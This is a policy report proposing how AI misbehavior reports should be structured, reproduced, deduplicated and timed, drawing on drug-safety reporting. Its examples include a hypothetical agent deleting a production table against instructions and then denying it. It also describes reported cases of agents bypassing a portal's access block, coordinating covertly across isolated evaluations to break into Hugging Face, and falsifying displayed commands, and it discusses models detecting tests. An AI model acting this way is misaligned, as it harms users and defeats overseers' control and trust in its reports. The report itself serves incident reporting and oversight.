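In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave six models 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting, and ran each task ten times per model. The tools were simulated and always returned the same reply to the same request, so any variation came from the models. The sequences of tools the agents used had a similarity score of 0.87, where 1 means identical. The inputs they gave the tools, such as a date or a search phrase, scored 0.69. Fewer than 5% of the final messages matched word for word.

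An investigator should therefore count a recurrence by what the agent did and not by its wording. The details still matter. Yagubyan found no significant link between variation in the details and success at the task, but in Fixit's case one such detail, the name of the database, determines whether the command is routine or disastrous.

Mehta ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions that required several searches, and found an average of 2.3 to 4.2 different sequences of actions per ten runs, depending on the model. Some mistakes were consistent, however. Questions where the agent used only one or two sequences and was usually wrong accounted for 61% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's errors and 25% of Llama 3.1 70B's. A single bad episode could therefore be a rare accident or something the agent would do nearly every time.

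An agent's behavior can vary between runs even when random sampling is turned off. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, running each task five times. Except on reasoning models that do not offer the setting, they set the temperature to zero, which should make a model always choose its most likely next word. Agents that could solve a task still often failed to do so consistently. They point to computing causes such as rounding errors and the number of other requests a server is handling. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, so there is little reason to expect more capable models to eliminate the problem.

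How much results vary between runs depends on the model. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) reports that, over three runs of a set of database tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 either passed every time or failed every time on 93% of tasks. DeepSeek-3.2 and GPT-4o did so on 78–79%.

All four studies used ordinary tasks, and several of the models are now old. The results show that one rerun is not enough, but an investigator cannot use them to predict how often a particular kind of misbehavior will recur.

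### Replay, rerun or vary the scenario

People use "reproduce" for several different tests. An AI form should distinguish at least these:

- **An exact replay** keeps everything the same, including the random seed (the number that determines a program's random choices) and the replies from tools. The aim is to get the same output. This is most realistic for an open-weight model on the reporter's own computer. A match is good evidence that the transcript is genuine, but says nothing about how often the behavior occurs.
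- **A rerun from the same starting point** restores the original situation and lets the system act afresh. Repeating it gives an estimate of how often the behavior returns in that situation.
- **A varied scenario** changes something on purpose, such as the wording of the request or the names of the databases. It can show whether the problem is wider than one prompt.

OpenAI uses something close to the second test before it releases a model. It takes recent conversations from real use and replaces the older model's response with one from the new model. It then looks for bad behavior in the new responses and estimates how often users will encounter it. After the release, it can check the estimate against real conversations. Agents are harder to rerun this way because their tools have to respond too, but the paper on this method, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*,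 reports promising results for agents that use tools heavily.

The form should record where a rerun started, because the starting point can affect how often the behavior recurs. A rerun of Fixit could begin with the engineer's first instruction or just before the delete command. If Fixit had already confused the two databases before the delete command, the later start would probably produce more deletions. In Yagubyan's study, 60% of the differences between runs first appeared in the first two steps, so starting late can remove much of the variation that the rerun is supposed to measure.

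A report can be sound even if the behavior does not recur when the scenario is varied. Rabanser and colleagues reworded each task five ways without changing its meaning, which made some models perform noticeably worse. If Fixit deletes the table only when the engineer says "tidy up" and never when she says "clean", that difference helps the developer understand the fault.

### What the reproduction record should contain

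The proposed reproduction record has one entry for each set of reruns. Suppose Fixit's maker reruns the deletion eight days after the episode:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who reran it, and when | Fixit's maker, 17 September 2026 |
| Event | Deletion of the orders table |
| Model version | northlake-2-20260805, as in the episode |
| Kind of rerun | From the same starting point |
| Starting point | The engineer's first instruction |
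| Held fixed | System prompt, tools, permissions, reasoning mode, sampling settings, no memory |
| Different | Databases restored from the previous night's backup, without that morning's orders; invented customers' names |
| Rule for counting a recurrence | Any command to delete a table in the production copy, even if the database refuses it |
| Runs planned | 20 |
| Runs completed | 20 |
| Recurrences | 2 |
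| Signs that the model recognised a test | None in its visible reasoning |
| Status | Recurred |

The investigator should write the rule for counting recurrences before starting the runs. Otherwise, they may be tempted to stretch it to include a run that was almost as bad, or to narrow it when the result is embarrassing. The maker has an interest in the result, so the reporting centre should be able to ask for the transcripts of all 20 runs.

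Nobody has yet done reruns to test whether the denial recurs. The denial needs its own entry, with reruns starting just before the engineer's question, because only 2 of the 20 runs contained a deletion that Fixit could deny. Any claim by Fixit that it left production alone would count as a recurrence, however it is worded.

Each event also needs a status that a reader can take in at a glance:

| Status | Meaning | Nearest E2B code |
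|---|---|---|
| Recurred | At least one run met the rule for counting | 1 |
| Did not recur | Someone completed the runs and none met the rule | 2 |
| Unclear | Someone reran it, but the result is missing or hard to judge | 3 |
| Not attempted | Nobody has tried | 4 |
| Not possible | Something essential is gone, or a rerun would be dangerous or illegal | 4 |
| Unknown | The sender does not know whether anyone has tried | Field left out |

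An AI form needs to separate "not attempted" from "not possible", although E2B does not. A developer can still run a test that was not attempted, but a "not possible" entry should include a reason, such as "version retired". "Did not recur" is a better label than "not reproducible", which suggests that nobody could ever reproduce the behavior.

A test on a newer version should have a separate entry. If Northlake has retired the original version, the status for the original is "not possible", even if its successor behaves well.

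### How many runs are enough

If the behavior has the same probability p of recurring in every run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing at least one recurrence in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The same formula applies to rare side effects in a drug trial.

| True rate of recurrence | Chance of at least one in 20 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 29 |
| 5% | 64% | 59 |
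| 1% | 18% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 2,995 |

Twenty runs are usually enough to find common behavior, but they will miss a 1-in-100 failure more than four times out of five. An agent that did something terrible once in 100 tasks would still be alarming if thousands of people used it.

**If the behavior doesn't recur**, the runs still put a limit on its rate. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the rate at which n runs would have only a 5% chance of all being clean, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For 20 clean runs this is 13.9%, so the investigator can say that the behavior probably recurs less than about 14% of the time from that starting point, but not that it has gone away. Dividing 3 by the number of runs approximates the bound, giving 15% here, and becomes more accurate as the number grows.

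**If the behavior recurs**, the simplest estimate of its rate is the number of recurrences divided by the number of runs. Fixit's 2 in 20 gives 10%, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 32%. This is the Clopper-Pearson interval, which excludes any rate at which the chance of two or more recurrences, or of two or fewer, is below 2.5%. The maker has shown that the deletion can happen again, but has only a rough idea of how often.

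Too few runs can also make a repair look better than it is. Suppose the maker changes Fixit's system prompt and then gets 20 clean runs. If the change had done nothing and the true rate were still 10%, there would be a 12% chance of getting 20 clean runs anyway. The maker would need 29 clean runs to bring that chance below 5%, and more if the original rate was lower.

These figures all assume that the runs are independent. Mehta made his runs as independent as possible by starting each with a fresh random seed and using tools that kept no record of earlier runs. He warns that a shared database modified by earlier runs would break the assumption, so Fixit's maker must restore both databases before every run. If it instead made four copies of the databases and used each for five runs, and all five runs on a copy always went the same way, the 20 runs would provide only as much evidence as four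 independent runs. The upper bound after a clean result would then rise from 14% to 53%.

The original episode should not count as one of the runs, since nobody would have rerun it if it had gone well. The record includes the number of runs planned because an investigator who stops at the first recurrence will tend to overestimate the rate.

The result applies only to the situation the investigator restored. A 10% rate for the engineer's request does not mean Fixit deletes the wrong table for 10% of its users.

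### When the model recognises a test

An AI model may be able to detect that a rerun is a test and may then behave differently, whereas a patient's skin reaction does not depend on whether a doctor is watching.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether each of 746 transcripts came from an evaluation or from real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial model families. The study tested how well models can tell the difference when asked, but not whether they think about it unprompted or act on it.

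Models sometimes mention, unprompted, that they might be in a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 did so in about 9% of transcripts in one alignment evaluation. Such mentions were extremely rare in the tests of rule-bending described in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), though that paper adds that models are probably sometimes aware of a test without writing it down. An investigator who finds no mention of a test in the visible reasoning should record that, but it is weak evidence that the model was unaware of the test.

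Researchers disagree about how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behavior. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that openly mentioning a test had little effect on how open-weight reasoning models behaved, while Aranguri and Bloom found that it made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), Abdelnabi and Salem manipulated models' awareness of being tested and found that the size and direction of the change in behavior varied from model to model. Li and colleagues point out that a model might behave well because someone is checking, or badly because nothing in a simulation has real consequences.

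*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise that it was being evaluated.

Reruns may therefore understate or overstate how often the behavior recurs. To reduce this error, the investigator should make the rerun look as much like the original as possible. If the reporter has replaced customers' names with labels, the investigator should replace the labels with realistic invented names, because a database full of customers called A, B and C would look like a test. OpenAI's method has an advantage here because the model sees the beginning of a real conversation.

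### Whether a valid report must be reproducible

There are reasonable arguments for accepting only reports that someone has reproduced. Anyone can invent a transcript in a few minutes, and a receiver with a small staff might spend days on it. Security researchers told Longpre and colleagues that reports differing only slightly in their prompts or outputs could flood a reporting system. Developers also find it much easier to fix a fault they can trigger themselves.

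**Reproduction should not be a condition of validity.** If a behavior recurs in 1% of runs, a reporter who reruns it 20 times has an 82% chance of not seeing it again. If reproduction were required, the receiver would then reject a true report. The requirement would most often exclude reports of rare behavior, which a reporting system is supposed to catch.

It would also let companies dismiss accurate reports. Longpre and colleagues note that problems in hosted software may be impossible to reproduce after the company has fixed them. Suppose Fixit's maker quietly added a confirmation step on 12 September. An engineer who tried to reproduce the deletion on 14 September would fail, and the maker could then reject the report even though the deletion had happened.

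Many reporters could not attempt a rerun. The maintainer whom one of AISI's agents emailed had no access to the agent. A hospital could not safely repeat a failure on its live booking system, and might not have a test copy.

Reproduction is a fairly weak test for fabrication, because a person could invent an episode that Fixit would produce if somebody tried it, and a genuine episode may never recur. The developer's logs are better evidence of whether the reported episode took place.

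Longpre and colleagues make the steps to reproduce a flaw optional in their form, along with any statistical evidence. That seems right for complaints from ordinary use. It is reasonable to ask more of people who report planned tests, because they usually have the test setup available. They should say how many runs they made, including those in which nothing went wrong, though a report without that number can still be valid.

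The receiver can use the reproduction status to decide what to do next. Among cases of similar severity, it makes sense for the receiver to send the ones that recur to the developer first, because its engineers can start work on them immediately. A severe case that did not recur in 20 runs should stay near the front of the queue, and the receiver should ask the developer to search its logs for similar episodes.

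## Follow up, merge and correct cases

Many first reports will lack one of the criteria, and others will describe an episode somebody has already reported. A receiver needs a procedure for handling both, and for correcting reports that turn out to be wrong.

### When a report fails a criterion

Suppose the shop first writes to Fixit's maker on 10 September and says only that it uses Fixit and lost 37 orders the previous morning. The message identifies an episode, a reporter and a product, but not the event (what Fixit did). The maker should keep the message, give it a number, mark the event as missing and ask the shop for it.

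EMA's edition of E2D(R1) tells companies to ask specific questions and to document every request and attempt. "What did Fixit do, and what had you told it to do?" will get a better answer than "Please provide further details." The guideline also encourages companies to use a targeted questionnaire, preferably when the report first comes in. They should also take the reporter's contact details then, since they may not get another chance. They should be careful when replying to a message marked private on somebody else's platform, because local privacy law may treat the reply as a breach of consent.

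The guideline does not set a number of follow-up attempts. For AI reports, a receiver could ask for the missing information at once, send a reminder a week later, try one other contact method, such as the telephone, and then stop. It should keep the incomplete case searchable, because a later report may supply the missing details.

The deadline does not start until the case meets the criteria, so a company that would rather not report has a reason not to ask for missing information. The log of attempts also lets a regulator see whether the company tried to get it.

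### Which cases to follow up first

Cases that are both serious and unexpected have the highest priority. Serious cases of a known reaction rank slightly lower, as do non-serious cases of an unknown one. Companies should also prioritise cases "of special interest", such as those involving reactions that a regulator has asked them to watch.

A drug reaction is unexpected if the label does not mention it, or if the reported reaction differs in nature or severity from the one on the label. If a company is unsure, it should treat the reaction as unexpected.

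An AI model's closest equivalent to a drug label is its system card. A behavior could count as expected if the card for that version describes it at the same severity. A general warning that AI makes mistakes would not be enough. But developers could make almost any behavior "expected" by publishing a long list of possible failures. Expectedness should therefore affect only the order of follow-up, and **the deadline should depend on the event's severity level and flags**, at least until system cards follow a common standard.

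### When the deadline runs

Day zero is the date when anyone working for the company, including a contractor, first has enough information to see that the case meets the criteria. If the firm that answers Fixit's support calls has the facts on Tuesday and sends them to the company on Friday, day zero is Tuesday.

An expedited report is due as soon as possible and no later than 15 calendar days after day zero. Regional rules may allow longer for other reports.

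If the company later receives relevant new information, the day it does so becomes day zero for a follow-up report, but the deadline for the first report does not change. Follow-up information that turns a non-serious case into a serious one can also make the case subject to expedited reporting. If the company is only correcting its own mistake, without new information, there is no new day zero.

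The next table applies these rules to Fixit's maker, assuming that the deletion qualifies for expedited reporting.

| Date in 2026 | What happens | Effect on the clock |
|---|---|---|
| 10 September | The shop says it uses Fixit and has lost 37 orders | None, because the event is missing |
| 11 September | The maker asks what Fixit did | None, but the maker logs the attempt |
| 15 September | The engineer says Fixit deleted the orders table against her instruction | Day zero; report due by 30 September |
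| 16 September | The maker sends its report | First deadline met |
| 17 September | The maker's reruns produce the deletion twice in 20 runs | New day zero; follow-up due by 2 October |
| 21 September | A clerk sees that he typed 11:40 instead of 11:04 | None; the maker sends an amendment |

ICH refers to information that a company receives. This report proposes also treating the maker's own rerun as new information, because otherwise a company could withhold its most useful result.

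If two companies are involved, such as Fixit's maker and Northlake, both could report the deletion, or each could leave it to the other. ICH wants drug companies to specify in their contracts who reports and how they exchange information, but the authorisation holder remains ultimately responsible. For AI, the company offering the product should be ultimately responsible, since it is the one the user knows.

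### The Medicare portal case

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents that a minister released to parliament to reconstruct what happened next. Times are in Australian Eastern Standard Time.

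| Date and time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 am | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident internally |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | The agency's security staff find the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal has a vulnerability |

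Other accounts, including The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, date the access to 18 June, which was still the date in California at the time.

The latest possible day zero is 12 August, because by then the security team had written up the incident and so presumably knew which model had run, when, and what it had done. Anyone who had read the logs could be the reporter. A 15-day limit would have required a report by 27 August, or earlier if somebody had understood the incident before the team documented it. OpenAI's email arrived 14 days after 27 August and 83 days after the break-in.

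The rule would not have helped during the first eight weeks or so, because its clock starts only when someone knows about the incident. OpenAI found the incident while looking back over "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and is now reviewing its agents' tests as far back as November 2025. A case found this way should show the date of the episode as well as day zero, so that readers can see how long the behavior went unnoticed.

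Faster detection can shorten that delay. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing that the company now monitors models in training in real time. He said this had allowed it to alert the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours.

The Medicare case might also not have qualified for expedited reporting under a rule that covered only serious harm. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, describing the impact as "relatively minor". OpenAI said the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records. But the agent bypassed a block after the portal had refused it, and the government did not notice. Cyprus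 Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why. The form should therefore include bypassing an access control among its flagged behaviors, and flagged cases should be expedited whatever their consequences.

Kwon said OpenAI delayed because it "wanted to understand more of the facts" before it spoke to those affected. He said it had since learned that it is better to inform people with partial information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Minimum criteria are useful here because they set how little a company needs to know before it reports. OpenAI had no such rule to follow, and it said the industry does "not yet have a clear standard" for reporting misalignment, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident'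 and need for more transparency*.

OpenAI's email went to an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public, where it sat for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials heard about it nine days after it arrived. Unlike an automated alert, a report from a person that already meets the criteria should start the receiver's clock on arrival, even if nobody has opened the message.

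The facts also changed after the announcement. Albanese first said that the agent might have interacted with three other public bodies' websites, and Marles said those interactions appeared to be "entirely normal". According to the later timeline, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one of the three, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Anyone who had deleted all three from the record after Marles's statement would have had to restore one. A receiver should therefore date each version of a case and keep the old ones.

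### Finding duplicates

Duplicates matter most when a few reports can prompt action. If two of the four linezolid reports had described the same patient, FDA would have had only three cases.

ICH lists several common causes of duplicates but does not estimate how often they occur. The AI counterparts in this table are proposals.

| Cause in drug reports | AI counterpart |
|---|---|
| A patient and a doctor report the same reaction | The engineer and her colleague report the same deletion |
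| Several doctors treating one patient report it | Several customers report the effects of one command |
| One person reports to both the company and the regulator | The engineer reports to both Fixit's maker and a reporting centre |
| Several companies report the same published case | Several hosts of an open-weight model report the same article |

Duplicate detection generally relies on similarities between reports, but ICH warns that two people may give different details of the same case. A program that looks for exact matches will miss some duplicates. For example, the engineer said Fixit worked from about 11:00 to 11:20, while the maker's log shows 10:57 to 11:17. Two reports of the Medicare case could also both be correct but give different dates.

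Looser matching can mistake unrelated reports for duplicates. Suppose a database holds 10,000 reports of the same reaction to the same drug, and the patients are spread evenly over two sexes, 60 years of age and 365 dates of onset. The chance that two unrelated reports agree on all three is 1 in 43,800. But 10,000 reports make about 50 million pairs, so roughly 1,140 pairs would agree by coincidence. Real patients cluster in certain age groups, so there would be even more coincidental matches.

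A rare detail is stronger evidence that two reports describe the same episode than several common ones. For AI, a matching run number or distinctive passage from a transcript can be almost conclusive, while "Fixit, 9 September, deleted a file" might fit dozens of episodes. The receiver should convert times to a single time zone and look for overlapping periods instead of identical ones.

If the receiver is unsure whether two reports describe the same case, it should mark them as possible duplicates and ask both reporters for a run number. Wrongly merging two cases is worse than leaving a duplicate for a while, because nobody is likely to look for a case that has been merged into another.

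### Identifiers and corrections

A case keeps the same worldwide identifier (C.1.8) when organisations pass it on, and each new sender adds its own name and identifier (C.1.1). The European Medicines Agency's edition of the E2B guide has fields for other identifiers of the same case (C.1.9), for linked reports (C.1.10.r), and for whether the sender is amending or nullifying an earlier report, and why (C.1.11).

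An organisation that forwards a case may add comments, but it must not change or leave out the facts it received unless it has new information. If Fixit's maker forwards the engineer's complaint to Northlake, it must keep the engineer's exact words, "it deleted our live orders table". Without this rule, each company in the chain could soften the account a little.

If a reporting centre finds that the engineer's report and the maker's report describe the same deletion, it should keep one, add any facts found only in the duplicate, and enter the duplicate's number in C.1.9. It can then nullify the duplicate.

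Nullification cancels a whole report, so it suits a duplicate or an incident that never happened. A wrong time or model version needs only an amendment. An AI register should keep the number of a nullified case visible, with the reason for nullifying it, because someone may already have cited the case.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced in its *Security incident disclosure* that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure. The company did not yet know whose agents were responsible.

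Under the proposed criteria, this case was incomplete. Hugging Face could identify the episode and supply a reporter, but it could not name the product. It also could not tell whether the agents had disobeyed their instructions or were obeying a criminal, so the case did not meet the event criterion either.

The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, an alert led OpenAI's staff to unexpected behavior by agents in a cybersecurity evaluation, but they saw no connection with Hugging Face. Staff made the connection on 20 July, according to OpenAI's technical report. They found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. The same account at an outside company had also appeared in both investigations.

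These rare details were better evidence of a match than the dates. OpenAI traces the relevant events to 8 July, Fortune (2026) says the attack started on 9 July, and the AI Incident Database dates the incident to 11 July. The dates probably refer to different events, since OpenAI says the agents first reached the internet on 8 July and compromised Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. E2B avoids this confusion by giving each event its own dates.

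Day zero for the combined case was 20 July, so an expedited report would have been due by 4 August. OpenAI informed Hugging Face the same day and went public on 21 July. OpenAI's 29 July update to its public notice (OpenAI, 2026) and its August technical report would count as follow-up.

**How many cases?** Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The agents came from separate evaluation runs, and OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. They mainly used two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model.

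| Unit | Number of cases |
|---|---|
| Agent that joined the attack | About 700 |
| Main model | 2 |
| Joint effort | 1 |

If one instruction launches several hundred agents, their joint work already counts as one episode. **Joint work should also count as one episode if the agents started with separate tasks but divided the work among themselves.** If an agent only uses what an earlier one left behind, the episodes remain separate and the sender links them.

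The Hugging Face intrusion is one case under this rule because the agents shared findings and gave each other assignments. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments. The runs in AISI's tests remain ten linked cases because later agents mostly picked up what others had left.

The drawback is that a single case could make the misbehavior of 700 agents look small. The record should therefore include the number of agents launched, the number that communicated and the number that joined in, broken down by model where possible. It should also include the number that held back, because a developer would want to know why they did. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the main part of the attack, more than 90% quickly joined, so a few dozen at most did not.

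OpenAI describes other misbehavior that belongs in linked cases. Two examples are enough to show the method. The identifiers are invented.

| Identifier | Case | Dates in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US-OPENAI-0101 | Agents in an evaluation take control of an internal software service | 26 June to 5 July |
| US-OPENAI-0102 | Agents break into Hugging Face | 8 to 13 July |
| US-OPENAI-0103 | Agents using another unreleased model regain control of the service with material that earlier agents left there | 19 July |

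The middle case would have these entries if OpenAI sent it to a reporting centre, which then forwarded it to a regulator:

| Element | OpenAI's record | The centre's copy |
|---|---|---|
| C.1.1 Sender's identifier | US-OPENAI-0102 | US-CENTRE-0877 |
| C.1.8 Worldwide identifier | US-OPENAI-0102 | US-OPENAI-0102 |
| C.1.9 Other identifiers | US-HUGGINGFACE-0016; AI Incident Database 1604 | The same |
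| C.1.10.r Linked reports | US-OPENAI-0101; US-OPENAI-0103 | The same |
| C.1.11 Amendment or nullification | Empty | Empty |

US-HUGGINGFACE-0016 is the number of Hugging Face's incomplete report of 16 July. Keeping it makes it possible to trace the case back to the people who first noticed the intrusion.

Incident 1604 is real, and the 12 published reports that the database had grouped under it by August all describe that one incident. METR and Redwood each published the independent review by Wijk and colleagues on their own site, so a clerk could count it twice but should list it as one source.

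The sender may need to amend some of the evidence later. Wijk and colleagues found that in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had made a command appear different from the one that ran. The alterations were small, but the sender should check important commands against logs that the agents could not change.

In the June case, OpenAI's responders investigated an alert on 27 June and linked it to agents that were using the internal service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation, and the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the messages at the time. Under the drug rule, day zero would not depend on what the leaders understood. If the responders had the necessary facts on 27 June and the case qualified for expedited reporting, the report would have been due by 12 July, while the agents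 were inside Hugging Face's systems.

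## Compare existing AI reporting forms and laws

The engineer at the online shop could already report Fixit through several public forms, and the law requires some AI developers to report certain incidents. None of these forms and laws uses exactly the four proposed criteria: an episode, a reporter, a system, and an event together with the instruction, policy or intent it went against. Several nearly match them, and some call for much more information.

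### Choices behind a reporting scheme

Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine US industries, including nuclear power, aviation and pharmaceuticals, and identified seven choices that shape any reporting scheme. The table applies these to two contrasting examples: FLARE-AI, a form built by Longpre and colleagues, and New York's RAISE Act, a law on the most powerful AI models that takes effect on 1 January 2027. Wei and Heim did not classify either example.

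| Choice | Options | FLARE-AI | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning from failures, or accountability for harm | Learning | Mainly accountability |
| Who submits and receives reports | Users, victims, companies, employees, outsiders, governments | Anyone can submit; developers, databases and agencies receive | Developers and the public submit; a state office receives |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | All three | Safety and security |
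| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm | Any stage | Mostly harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary | Mandatory for developers |
| Who learns the reporter's identity | Everyone, the receiver only, or nobody | The reporter decides | The state office |
| What happens afterwards | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Sharing | Annual public summary, possible penalties |

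The policy goal affects most of the other choices. Wei and Heim found few schemes that aim at both learning and accountability, because the two goals need conflicting designs. A company will hesitate to report its own mistake to an agency that can fine it. Pursuing both goals may therefore take more than one scheme. Other industries already run several at once. The Federal Aviation Administration alone has at least eight voluntary programs for different groups, such as pilots, dispatchers and technicians.

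Minimum criteria can serve either goal, since they determine only whether there is a case. They become more useful as reporting schemes are added, because several offices may then receive reports of the same episode and need to recognise that it is the same one.

### What 12 forms ask for

Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems, ten between July and September 2025 and two in January 2026, so some may have changed since. They counted the fields on each form and checked it for 29 kinds of information, such as the date, the severity and the steps to reproduce the problem.

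| Form | Required fields | Total fields | Kinds of information | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security flaws (Bugcrowd) | 4 | 7 | 11 | No |
| Anthropic, security flaws (HackerOne) | 5 | 9–20 | 10 | Yes |
| AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities | 6 | 13–19 | 11 | No |
| OpenAI, content complaints | 6–9 | 12–15 | 8 | No |
| AI Incident Database | 7 | 19 | 9 | Yes |
| OECD reporting framework | 7 | 29 | 21 | No |
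| Google, AI security flaws | 8–9 | 10–12 | 12 | No |
| AIAAIC, a repository of AI incidents and controversies | 9 | 10 | 9 | No |
| 0DIN, Mozilla's AI bug bounty | 9 | 10 | 9 | No |
| CERT/CC, which coordinates fixes to software | 13 | 23–29 | 13 | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS, for attacks on AI | 15 | 53 | 19 | No |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | 18–20 | 28–45 | 17 | No |

(The OECD framework is not yet open to the public, but some governments, including the Dutch, use it to share information internally.)

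A form can cover many kinds of information but require few of them. The OECD framework covers 21 of the 29 kinds and has 7 required fields, while 0DIN covers only 9 kinds but requires 9 of its 10 fields. Many people will skip optional questions, so these figures show what a form can collect, not what it usually collects.

Only three forms accept anonymous reports. Most of the others require the reporter's name, so an engineer who fears for her job would have to identify herself or not report.

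She might also struggle to find the right form. Many of the AI researchers Longpre and colleagues spoke to did not know they could report flaws to OpenAI or Anthropic. Developers often have two or three addresses for different kinds of report, and it is hard to guess which reports belong where. Google, for example, defines four categories of prompt attack but accepts only three through its form. Four of the 12 forms take only vulnerabilities, which mostly means weaknesses an attacker could exploit. Those forms would probably exclude Fixit's deletion because no attacker was involved.

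Several recipients said that knowing whether the reporter has already published the problem, or is about to, was critical for deciding what to handle first. Only the CERT/CC and Google forms include this question. The proposed AI form should include it too, though the answer doesn't affect whether a report is valid.

### How FLARE-AI works

FLARE-AI takes reporters through eight steps, the first of which has three yes-or-no questions. One screens out child sexual abuse material. The other two are whether the problem has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intent could use it. FLARE-AI uses the answers to classify the report as a real-world incident, security incident, vulnerability or hazard, then shows only the questions relevant to that type of report.

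The form has up to 30 fields, of which the main text of the paper says 6 are required. (An appendix says 6 to 8.) The required ones are:

- an identifier for the reporter
- the AI system
- the type of flaw
- a description
- the kind of impact
- a timestamp

The reporter can leave out contact details. Optional fields include a session number for finding the logs, statistical evidence, the policy the system may have broken, and files with a description of each.

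Four of the six correspond roughly to the proposed criteria. The impact category should not be compulsory, because a near miss may have no impact. If the database had refused Fixit's command, the engineer would have had to pick a harm that never occurred. The type of flaw should also be left to the receiver, at least until there is a tested vocabulary.

FLARE-AI also accepts reports that don't describe a specific episode, such as a general warning that a certain kind of prompt gets past a model's safeguards. A developer can use such warnings to fix a flaw, but a register that counts episodes should file these warnings separately.

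Reporters may leave out important details even when a form has room for them. Longpre and colleagues include a sample report, written by experts, about a researcher who extracted part of a model's weights. The report lists the system as "OpenAI (ChatGPT, API, Playground)", which covers three ways of reaching a model, and gives the version as "GPT-3.5-Turbo", with no snapshot date. The description also mentions two older models that are missing from the system field.

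The reporter can download the finished report or send it to any of dozens of developers, agencies and databases at once. This addresses one of the worst problems in the survey, which is that a person who finds a flaw in several companies' models has to fill in a different form for each. Sending a report to many recipients could also create many copies of it. The sample carries a unique identifier, and recipients could recognise the copies if they all kept that identifier, as drug companies do with the worldwide identifier of a case.

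Longpre and colleagues describe FLARE-AI as a coordination tool. It does not format reports for regulators, and they have not yet measured whether it leads to more or better reports.

### Two proposals for standard fields

*Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) compared the fields of the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository. Neither had fields for application version, severity, cause, or harm to property, mental health or human rights. The AI Incident Database recorded the developer and deployer but had no separate field for the application's name.

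The comparison dates from about September 2024, when the AI Incident Database held 759 incidents. By July 2026 it held more than 1,500, according to a count by Bieringer and colleagues. If the database still has no version field, a researcher checking whether a new model misbehaves less than its predecessor will have to search the news articles behind each incident for the model version.

Agarwal and Nene propose a schema with 30 fields, including one for the version. Four fields hold details about the submitter and their sources, and these are not public. The schema has no field for prompts, settings or attempts to reproduce the behavior, so it suits a public catalogue better than an investigation.

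They also object to some entries. AIAAIC lists smog from the gas turbines at an xAI data center, which is a real grievance but not something an AI application did. The proposed event criterion would exclude it for the same reason.

The scheme for AI security incidents by Bieringer and colleagues covers more technical detail, with fields for the model version, the weights or other exact specification, the system prompt, and who had access to what. It allows anonymous reports. It also keeps separate, linked records for vulnerabilities and incidents, since one vulnerability can lead to several incidents and one incident can involve several vulnerabilities. An AI misbehavior register could use similar links to connect many episodes to one underlying fault.

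The form has no field for whether anyone has reproduced the incident. Its example for the comments field is an attack that works on version 1.3 of a model but not on 1.2 or 1.4. Results like this should go in a structured field, because nobody can search for them reliably in free text.

Three people used the scheme to code five incidents and agreed fairly well, with an average overlap of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement. They disagreed most about harm and about whether an incident could affect other systems. ChatGPT's overlap with the human coders was only about 0.55, so Bieringer and colleagues advise using such models only to assist people.

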